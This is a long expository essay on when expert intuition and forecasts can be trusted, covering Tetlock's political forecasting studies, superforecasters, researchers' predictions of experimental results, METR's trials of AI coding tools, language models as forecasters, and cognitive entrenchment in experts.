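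People may also act on a poor judgment when they have a better option. Tversky reports an experiment in which 20 students predicted the results of 14 football games a week for five weeks and said how likely each prediction was to be right. They could then bet on the prediction or on a lottery with the same stated chance of winning. Even at the same stated probability, they preferred to bet on their predictions more when they felt they knew more about the game. Their predictions were right 64% of the time, while the lotteries would have won 73%. *The Effect of Information Strength and Weight on Behavior in Financial Markets* describes a similar failure in laboratory markets, where participants did not know themselves well enough to stop trading when they were biased. Software developers have also felt that AI tools were speeding up their work when the tools were not.

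The second weakness does most harm when a professional is skilled at one task but not another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be very good at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are too cheap. He may not notice that the second question is outside his skill, because it concerns a company he knows well. His success with short-term questions can also make him more confident about long-term ones, where feedback comes late and is hard to interpret. Political experts are in the same situation.

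Klein thought that the experts he had studied were less prone to this. In his experience, weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to judge matters outside their field, and structural engineers will say when a question belongs to a chemical engineer. These experts work with standard methods and clear feedback, and suffer direct consequences when they are wrong. This is Klein's observation rather than a measurement, but it fits the evidence on weather forecasters.

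### What a listener can infer

An expert's certainty is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the expert feels certain more often when right than when wrong. The clinicians' correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy shows how weak that evidence can be. Suppose clinicians are right in half of all judgments and confident in half of all judgments. With that correlation, 57.5% of the confident judgments will be right, compared with 42.5% of the others. A patient who starts at even odds should therefore raise them only slightly on hearing that the clinician is confident. The unskilled selector's confidence should not change the estimated odds that she is right.

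If a listener knows that 90% of a forecaster's past 90% forecasts came true, they can treat the next such forecast as about 90% likely to come true, provided it concerns the same kind of event. Without such a record, the listener has to judge the forecaster by Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. An expert's doubt may be more useful than her certainty, because it may mean she has noticed something unusual about the case. But someone who has never learned the normal pattern won't notice when a case doesn't fit it, so the absence of doubt doesn't mean the case is normal.

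## Tetlock's study of political experts and what followed

Kahneman and Klein's main example of an unpredictable environment is long-term politics. Their evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years collecting experts' forecasts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

### Whom the experts beat

Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Most of their forecasts covered the next one, three or five years. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, for each question the experts rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. The outcomes might be that a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or that an economy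 would grow by less than 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or more than 3.25%.

*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) puts the total at about 29,000 predictions, but Quillette's *Inside the Superforecasters* (2015) puts it at 82,000. The larger figure probably counts the probability of each outcome separately.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination and compared them with several benchmarks. The simplest was an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which amounts to giving all three outcomes the same probability.

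| Rival | How the experts did |
|---|---|
| Equal odds on every outcome (the "chimp") | Slightly better |
| Undergraduates at Berkeley | Better |
| Experts from other fields | About the same |
| Simple extrapolation of past rates or trends | Usually no better, often worse |
| Formal statistical models | Much worse |

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the common summary that Tetlock's experts did no better than the chimp, and complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. Kahneman and Klein's statement that the experts did no better than "untrained readers of newspapers" also needs correcting. The people who matched the specialists were highly educated experts working outside their own fields, and the undergraduates, who were closer to untrained readers, did worse. So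 general education and some knowledge of world affairs seem to have helped, but specializing in the country or topic in question added little.

The critic Louis Menand, quoted in the blog post *Rats smarter than Yale undergrads* (2012), reports Tetlock's finding that knowing a lot can make a forecaster less reliable than knowing a little. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, mentions an experiment that may help explain this. The psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people a blurred picture that gradually became clearer. People who watched from the beginning took longer to recognize it than people who started halfway through, apparently because they had formed wrong guesses and clung to them. A former deputy director of the CIA told Tetlock that the first analysts to see that East Germany was collapsing were new to the subject, and that the veterans were the slowest.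 This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that long experience can delay recognition.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The experts' way of thinking mattered more to their accuracy than their specialty. Tetlock called some of them hedgehogs and others foxes, after an old saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain events with one favourite theory and apply it confidently to new cases, while foxes combine ideas from several sources, look for objections and change their minds more readily.

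According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, while foxes did better and sometimes also beat simple extrapolation. Both groups were only a little way from chance. A chapter summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, reports that foxes still did much worse than formal models, and that hedgehogs did worst when they made long-term forecasts in their own specialty.

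A knowledgeable forecaster can score worse than a chimp if she is overconfident. Suppose she picks the right answer to yes-or-no questions 70% of the time. If she gives each answer a 70% chance, her average Brier score will be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% every time, it will be 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score the chimp gets by, in effect, saying 50% to everything. If she says 95%, it will be about 0.27, which is worse than the chimp's score.

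According to Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedgehogs* (2011), the economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs by arguing that they do best at conditional forecasts, such as how much the economy would grow if the government spent heavily to stimulate it. This may be true, and Tetlock's main results don't rule it out. But we can score such a forecast only if the government spends the money, and even then many other things will affect growth.

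Tetlock also found that better-known and more frequently quoted experts tended to make less reliable forecasts, as Shrink Rap Radio reports from a review of the book. Fame itself may not be the cause, since journalists probably prefer guests with a bold, simple story, and hedgehogs are more likely to have one. Famous forecasters also have little reason to let anyone score their forecasts. At a conference that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) describes, Tetlock said the best they can do in a numerical contest is tie, and that they risk losing status if they are wrong.

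### Is long-term political forecasting impossible?

Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment for the experts' failure and called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible". They asked readers to imagine that the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how.

Their conclusion goes beyond Tetlock's evidence. His main study covered forecasts of no more than five years, and Tetlock and colleagues say it had no data bearing directly on whether longer forecasts are futile. Even within five years, the formal models did much better than the experts, so at least part of the failure was the experts' own. Accidents can change the course of a century, as the three eggs show, but some narrower questions may depend much less on them.

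The economist Bryan Caplan thought Tetlock had been unfair to the experts. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he points out that Tetlock deliberately left out questions that experts would find too easy to be worth their time. This removed the questions on which experts agree, where they may know far more than the public. Caplan later complained, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, that the questions were too hard for experts and too easy for chimps, the stand-in for random guessing. For example, someone who knows nothing about economics might expect growth of 30% a year, but could see roughly where the answer lies from the three options in the economic growth question.

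Caplan's objection is a good reason not to conclude that experts know nothing. But it doesn't explain why they forecast less accurately than extrapolation and formal models did on the same questions, or why specialists did no better than experts from other fields. Caplan himself accepts that experts are overconfident about controversial questions, which are the ones the public is most likely to hear them discuss.

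### The Good Judgment Project

Later tournaments tested whether people could do better over shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five teams and a control group answer hundreds of questions about world events. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions were about events more than a month but less than a year ahead. Here too, the organizers left out easy questions, choosing ones for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%.

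The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. Its volunteers beat the control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts. After the first year, the project named the most accurate 2% superforecasters and put 60 of them into teams of 12, as Edge's *A Short Course in Superforecasting* describes. Many were scientists or software engineers, but they also included a pharmacist and a Pilates instructor.

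The superforecasters did well again in their second year. If their first-year success had been only luck, they should have fallen back to average, as the top investment advisers Kahneman studied tended to. But part of their second-year success may have come from their new teammates, so those results don't measure individual skill alone.

Tetlock and colleagues estimate that selecting superforecasters improves accuracy by 25% to 40% and that training improves it by 8% to 12%. If ordinary forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.20, for example, training would lower it to about 0.18, and replacing them with superforecasters would lower it to between 0.12 and 0.15. Training had a smaller effect, but it took only about an hour.

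Tetlock also credits teamwork, but *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) argues that uncontrolled differences in method affected the project's statistical conclusions about teams and training.

Combining forecasts also helps, partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose two people give an event a 90% and a 50% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. If we average their forecasts first, we get 70%, which gets a better score of 0.09. An averaged forecast can never score worse than the average of the individual scores, and it scores better whenever the forecasters disagree. So it is no great achievement for a combined forecast to beat the typical member of a group. Beating nearly every member is more impressive, and it can happen because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel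 out.

Forecasts were less accurate for events further in the future. In IARPA's tournament, superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't about as well 400 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 80 days ahead. The tournament had no questions about the more distant future. Tetlock said that in his earlier studies, hardly anyone did appreciably better than random guessing five years ahead, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation. Researchers have since asked superforecasters about AI decades from now, but they earned that title by forecasting events a few months away.

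### Forecasts 25 years ahead

Tetlock had also asked a few people about much more distant events. In 1988 and 1997 he asked which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. He chose these questions because such changes are rare and slow, which gave forecasters a fair chance. The last outcomes were not known until 2022.

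Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had done substantial professional work on the topic, and the others were well-educated generalists. The table gives both groups' Brier scores, along with those of two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change. The other always sets the probability of change to the percentage of cases in which a change later occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

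| Question | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | Predict no change | Predict the true average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

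The nuclear experts clearly beat both the generalists and the simple rules at 10 and 25 years. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave changes that happened an average probability of 72% and changes that didn't happen 9%, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. Experts were also wrong less often when they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear in a given period (23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts).

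The border specialists had no such advantage. They beat the simple rules by about the same amount as everyone else did. With each additional year, their errors also grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about nuclear weapons.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of nuclear proliferation is more developed than the science of how countries break up. Experts know what materials and engineering a bomb requires, but nobody has an equally good list of what it takes to break up a country. The nuclear experts may have needed only a few facts, such as whether a government had an active weapons programme, whether it feared for its survival, and whether allies or sanctions could change its mind. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons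 the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

The nuclear experts also handled long periods more consistently. If the risk stays constant and each period is independent, the chance that an event happens at least once in T periods is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

Here f is the chance in one period. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years should therefore give it 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, over 25 years. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little, but the nuclear experts came closest to the formula. (The formula would be the wrong standard if the risk changed over time.)

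The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988, four of them nuclear experts, and 34 in 1997, 11 of them nuclear experts. The nuclear results depend on three countries, two of which count twice because Tetlock asked about them in both years. The statistical tests treat each country at each horizon as a separate case, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Participants also judged about one country a minute, although this handicapped both groups.

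A single event can decide which forecasters score better. In 1997 the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 5% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better, but a single nuclear strike would have reversed the ranking. We can't tell from this one outcome whether the experts judged the risk better or were just less worried in a period when no weapon was used.

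### Predictability by question and horizon

Despite its weaknesses, the long-range study counts against Kahneman and Klein's claim that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Its nuclear experts did better 25 years ahead than many of Tetlock's earlier experts had done over five years or less. Few similar records exist to test this further, partly because old forecasts are often too vague to check. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that helped fund the study's analysis, has found this problem in old forecasts.

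Accuracy relative to the simple rules didn't always decline over longer periods either. At 25 years, the nuclear experts' Brier score (lower is better) was half that of a rule that always forecast the true average rate. At five years they only equalled the rule, because almost nothing happened in that time and there was little to predict. The border forecasters' advantage over the same rule shrank from about a third at five years to about an eighth at 25. Validity therefore varies within world politics, depending on what the forecaster is trying to predict and how far ahead, and calling the whole field predictable or unpredictable would be misleading.

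It is harder to say how much frequent scoring contributed to the later forecasters' success. The Good Judgment Project also used shorter horizons, selected its best people, trained them, put them in teams and combined their answers, so comparing it with Tetlock's first study can't isolate the effect of scoring. IARPA also scored the control group's forecasts, and the project still beat that group. Tetlock believes that practice with real questions matters more in the long run than training. This is plausible, but he offers it as a judgment, not a measured effect.

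There is better evidence that scoring helps to identify good forecasters. Choosing superforecasters had the largest effect of any method Tetlock and colleagues list, and this required a year of scores. The nuclear experts did well without such scoring, apparently because they understood what it takes to build a bomb. Frequent scores are therefore not always necessary for good forecasts, but without them it can take 25 years to find out whose forecasts are good.

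## How well researchers predict experiments in their own field

Experiments are a convenient test of scientific intuition because researchers may learn within weeks whether their predictions were right, whereas Tetlock's nuclear forecasters waited 25 years for their last scores. Experimental results should also be easier to predict than world politics, because the experimenter controls most of the conditions and changes only one or two.

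### Forecasts of a button-pressing experiment

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 behavioural economists, other economists and psychologists to forecast the results of an experiment on motivation. Nearly 10,000 online workers had pressed the "a" and "b" keys in turn for ten minutes, earning a point for each pair. They were split into 18 groups whose instructions differed in only one paragraph, which might offer a bonus, promise money to charity or compare the worker with other people. The academics saw the average scores of three groups and predicted those of the other 15.

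The average of all 208 forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual scores and missed them by 94 points, or about 5%. Individual academics missed by 169 points on average, and 96% of them did worse than the averaged forecast. For any single group of workers, 37% of the academics came closer than the averaged forecast, but they were mostly different people each time. Averaging just five forecasts reduced the typical error to 114 points.

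Full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors and, if anything, slightly less. Academics with more citations, with papers on the incentive in question or with experience of online workers did no better than the others. The academics had expected their most-cited colleagues to do best. The mistake is understandable, because researchers rarely record such forecasts and so can't compare a colleague's reputation with her accuracy.

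Students and online workers made larger errors than the academics, largely because they misjudged how hard people would work overall. They ranked the 15 groups just as well, so the academics' expertise would not have helped a manager who only wanted to know which incentive works best. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged the online workers' forecasts, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.83 for the academics.

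A forecaster's track record was a better guide to accuracy than academic rank. DellaVigna and Pope picked the most promising fifth of the students using their accuracy on some of the experimental groups, along with measures of effort and confidence. These students beat the academics by 15% when predicting results for other groups. However, the experiment was artificial, and the survey took only about 15 minutes. Economists might have a larger advantage on questions about prices or health insurance, where they have more specialist knowledge.

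### Replications and altered abstracts

Researchers have also tried to predict which published findings will hold up when someone repeats the study. Some replication projects ran prediction markets, in which people trade a contract that pays out if the finding replicates. The contract's price serves as a rough probability of replication. *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* describes two such projects, one on 18 economics experiments and one on 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects with 103 findings. According to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, the markets were right about 73% of the findings and surveys of researchers about 66%. Both figures are well above the 50% expected from random guessing, but if most findings had failed, always predicting failure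 would also have beaten 50%.

Neuroscientists did slightly worse on a different test. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took 200 abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with a different result, for example by turning a decrease into an increase (*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*). In the test, called BrainBench, participants pick the real version. The 171 neuroscientists who took it were right 63.4% of the time, and 15 language models averaged 81.4%. When Luo and colleagues counted only answers from the fifth of participants who rated themselves most expert on each question, human accuracy rose to 66.2%.

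Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences with the result, so they apparently also used the background and methods. But scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and the background may hint at it, for instance by introducing the brain region that turned out to matter. BrainBench may therefore overstate how well either people or models could have predicted the same experiments beforehand.

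### Choosing between two machine learning ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave AI researchers a test closer to a real decision. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to answer requests it should refuse. Each pair came from a single paper that had compared the two methods on at least three benchmarks (standard tests with numerical scores), and the method that did better on more benchmarks counted as the winner. A language model extracted the pairs and described each method without its results, and students checked the test pairs against the original papers.

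Wen and colleagues compared experts with an AI model on 45 pairs from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They recruited five researchers for each of five topics. Most of the researchers had published on their topic, and they spent about nine minutes on each pair. By majority vote, they picked the winner in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that Wen and colleagues had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, picked the winner in 29, or 64.4%.

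Wen and colleagues call these 45 pairs challenging, but the only selection they describe is by topic. The pairs seem harder than most, since the same model got 77% on the full set of 1,585. Still, any such pair would be fairly hard. Someone had thought each method worth developing or comparing, so probably few were obviously bad. A short description also leaves out details that can decide the result. The size of the win didn't matter either, so a method that led by a fraction of a point on two benchmarks out of three counted as the winner, even if repeating the tests might have reversed the order.

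With only 45 pairs, the experts' score of 48.9% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 63%, so they may have had some skill. The model's lead is also less impressive as a count, seven pairs, than as a percentage. But the results contain little evidence that the experts did have skill. Wen and colleagues report that individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, whereas five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. They also report 60% accuracy for the best expert on each topic, but they chose those experts using the same answers. If five people guess on nine pairs each, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average.

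The experts' score also doesn't show that the results were unpredictable. Before the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time, even with a search of the research literature that made it noticeably more accurate. After training on 6,000 pairs with the answers, it reached 77% on methods it had not seen. The descriptions therefore contained useful cues, which the model learned from far more scored examples than any researcher gets to practice on. *Forecasting Research Success Through Learned Comparison of Scientific Ideas* reports a similar result with 11,488 pairs, on which a small model trained this way scored 77.1% and the much more powerful GPT-5 scored 61.1%.

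Some of these cues may indicate what gets published rather than what works. Wen and colleagues therefore tested their model on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right. This is encouraging, but random guessing would get at least 21 right about one time in twelve.

### Ideas before and after the experiment

The unpublished projects came from a study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. Experts had rated a set of research ideas on a scale from 1 to 10, some by human researchers and some by an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then assigned 43 of the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and writing a short paper. New reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing whose idea each one was:

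| Source of idea | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (19 ideas) | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI (24 ideas) | 6.0 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Experts rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas before the experiments, but the AI ideas lost that advantage once someone tried them. Their lower final scores could be due to chance, but their larger drop in score probably isn't. For most measures, an idea's rating before the experiment correlated only weakly with its rating afterwards, so the experts could not reliably tell which ideas would turn out well. Their predictions about the human ideas look accurate in the table only because it shows averages.

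The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did. One said that the result was hard to predict, but that the paper would be solid if the experiments succeeded. After the experiments, nearly all reviewers discussed the results, and they also noticed weak comparisons and heavy computing requirements that earlier reviewers had overlooked. All the ideas were for small projects on how to phrase instructions to a language model, so the ratings may be more or less reliable for other kinds of research.

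### Developers' forecasts of their own speed

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether experienced software developers can judge if a tool saves them time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* covered 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. Each developer listed tasks that needed doing and, before starting each one, estimated how long it would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI tools for that task, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with the Claude models of early 2025. The developers completed 246 tasks and recorded how long they took.

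The trial also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts, who read a detailed description of the design and could earn at least $50 for an accurate answer. Here are the results for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI:

| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
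| Developers' own estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Machine learning experts were no better than economists at predicting AI's effect on the developers' time.

The developers were much better at predicting how long individual tasks would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. Developers find out how long each task takes, so they can learn to estimate it. But they do each task only once, either with AI or without it, and have to imagine how long it would have taken the other way. How the work feels may mislead them. Some developers said that AI made their work less tiring, and they might have mistaken ease for speed, although Becker and colleagues found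 no clear evidence for this.

With so few developers, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. The setting was also unusual, because the developers worked on very large projects that they knew extremely well. Becker and colleagues found signs that the projects' size, the developers' familiarity with them, and unreliable AI output all contributed to the slowdown. The developers accepted less than 44% of the code the AI suggested. AI could well have saved time on a small new project, even in early 2025.

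In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the first one. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that he thought would take AI two hours and him twenty. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most. METR thinks developers were probably getting more benefit from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

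These refusals also show how strongly the developers believed in the tools, but the first trial gives reason not to treat that belief as a measure of how much the tools help. For a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The median estimate for speed was higher, at three times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, they may have overreacted to it, or their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

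METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed on at least two questions that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could inspect the public output of only two, and concluded that both were exaggerating. None of this establishes that the typical answer is too high, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

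### What makes a result predictable

The percentages in these studies are hard to compare because the questions were selected differently in each one. Research on language models as forecasters is more useful here, since a model can predict the results of hundreds of experiments under controlled conditions. We can use this research to learn which results are easier to predict, but not how well people would predict them.

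In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five models predict how 269 changes to working machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The models saw the existing program, its score and the proposed change. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Every model did better when Bansal and colleagues left out changes that made little difference, because the direction of a tiny effect may depend on which data happened to be in the test. This may partly explain why Wen's experts, who had to pick winners however small the margin, did so badly.

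The size of a change was harder to predict than its direction. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual changes, so its R² (the square of the correlation) was 0.49. Bansal and colleagues note that all five models underestimated large changes. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted about 6 points, on average, when the true change was 10. But an imperfect forecaster should predict less extreme results than actually occur, just as the Israeli officers should have predicted fewer top grades. Forecasts that minimized squared error would average R² × 10, or about 5 points, for a 10-point change. By that standard, Claude Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too extreme, and so were those of the other four models.

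Predictability also varies widely within machine learning. Claude Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on a task about recognizing abusive comments but only 0.39 on one about identifying dog breeds from photographs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found a similar difference between stages of building a language model. It tested whether a model's forecasts, made partway through a set of training runs, helped to choose which run to continue. They helped during pretraining, when a language model learns from large amounts of text. In the later stages, which adjust its behaviour, they were no better than continuing the run that was ahead. A researcher might therefore have good intuition about one stage and little about the next.

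Some of the error comes from chance, and researchers can measure how much by repeating an experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) reran 24 machine learning experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. They used the spread of the results to estimate how well a perfect forecaster, who knew the true average result of every experiment, could do on their 1,173 prediction questions. That forecaster would still make about a third as much error as someone who always predicted the previous score. The language models closed about half of the gap between the two. Similar reruns of the studies behind Wen's 45 pairs would show how many of the winners won by luck.

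In the main part of their study, Jaffe and Sherburn had 24 human experts and 20 models design experiments to solve research problems. The best model matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time. But the strongest humans were better at checking whether an improvement was real. They first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A researcher may therefore be good at judging whether a result is real even if she couldn't have predicted it.

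## Expertise when the environment changes

AI researchers learn to predict the results of experiments by using the methods of their time, and those methods keep changing. Kahneman and Klein require a stable relationship between cues and outcomes, but a relationship can hold for twenty years and then break down. How well an expert copes depends partly on whether she learned why the relationship held.

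### Routine and adaptive expertise

In *Two Courses of Expertise* (1984), the psychologists Hatano and Inagaki distinguish two results of long practice. Routine experts are fast, accurate and almost automatic, but only while materials and conditions stay the same. Adaptive experts also understand why their procedures work, so they can alter them when conditions change. An amateur gardener may grow African violets for years by following instructions in a greenhouse with automatic controls, and never learn what the plants need. A farmer who works outdoors is more likely to learn what plants need, because he has to cope with odd weather and plant diseases.

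Routine skill can be remarkable. The best abacus calculators do sums on an imagined abacus. Hatano and his colleagues found that they could repeat 15 digits forwards or backwards, but their memory for letters and the names of fruit was ordinary.

According to Hatano and Inagaki, a person understands a skill if she can explain why it works, or can at least judge which variations would work or adapt it to new conditions. Routine and adaptive experts do equally well on familiar tasks, so researchers can tell them apart only by giving them unfamiliar ones. *How experts deal with novel situations* (Bohle Carbonell, Stalmeijer and colleagues, 2014) reviews 21 studies. A common method is to train people on a task and then give them a more complex version. Other researchers asked people, or their colleagues, how well they handle emergencies or learn new technologies. Such ratings are a poor substitute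 for a test, because people may overestimate their own flexibility.

Bohle Carbonell and colleagues also found little agreement on how new a situation has to be. Ward, Gore and colleagues collected 140 publications on expertise and adaptation for *Adaptive skill as the conditio sine qua non of expertise* (2018) and found that most were theoretical and few contained data.

Hatano and Inagaki speculated that people are more likely to become adaptive experts when conditions vary, when they can experiment without losing much, and when those around them value understanding more than speed. If they are right, the best conditions for developing skilled intuition may not be the best preparation for change, because someone who learns from perfectly regular cues and instant feedback can become very accurate without needing to ask why the cues work.

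### When skill gets in the way

In 1989 Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had experts and novices play bridge against a computer under altered rules. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008) that changes to the game's deep structure hurt experts more than they hurt novices, while changes to its appearance hurt novices more. But the experts still outplayed the novices. An expert whose score fell from 90 to 70 would have lost more than a novice whose score fell from 50 to 45, but would still be the better player.

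Bilalić and colleagues object that the altered game was a new game, in which the bridge players were not experts. This is true, but professionals are in the same position whenever their field changes.

Similar findings have not always replicated. In 1995, Hecht and Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the water surface in a tilted container. In a more controlled replication two years later, Vasta and colleagues found that people with this kind of experience did better than others.

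People who are used to one method can also miss a better one, even when the rules have not changed. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with jugs. The same long method solved the first five. More than 80% of participants kept using it on two puzzles that a shorter method could also solve, and 64% failed the next puzzle, which only the shorter method could solve. Only 5% of people who had not done the first five puzzles failed that one.

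Bilalić and colleagues tested strong chess players for this effect. They showed each player a position with a famous checkmate in five moves and a less familiar one in three, and asked for the shortest win. Anyone who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that only the shorter mate worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

| Level | Players | Found the shorter mate with the familiar one present | Found it with the familiar one removed |
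|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | Not tested |
| International master | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 8 | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | 8 | Not tested | 0% |

The familiar mate therefore made the international masters perform about as well as much weaker Class A players. All the experts saw the familiar mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically less than ten seconds. They may not have searched as widely as they thought. Eye-movement recordings from similar problems show that players who choose the familiar move keep looking at it throughout. Twelve chess experts also underestimated the effect, guessing that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate.

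The familiar mate still won the game in these positions. Bilalić and colleagues also used a position in which the familiar move led to a forced loss, and only 13% of candidate masters found the right move.

Their last experiment came closer to a changing environment. They showed 12 specialists in a particular opening three positions in turn. A standard plan worked in the first. In the second, one piece stood on a different square and the plan failed, as these players knew. In the third, that piece was still on the new square, but other differences made the plan work again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and nobody else did. Most players thought of the plan but rejected it. They seem to have remembered that it fails in such positions without checking whether the reason still applied. (Nobody saw the third position without the other two, so some might have missed the plan anyway.)

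Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, calls the general problem cognitive entrenchment, meaning that an expert's way of organizing knowledge of a field has become very stable. He argues that entrenchment depends on expertise, the task environment and what people pay attention to, so experts can avoid it. The chess results support him on one point, because more skill did not make players more rigid. The strongest players were the least likely to miss the better move.

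### What decides whether experts adapt

Experienced people often adjust better than beginners. Robinson, Shalin and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, observed emergency doctors at work. Fully licensed doctors changed how they set goals for patients and resolved uncertainties to suit circumstances such as the difficulty of the case or the shift, while trainees did not. However, these were everyday variations, and the study did not measure whether patients did better as a result.

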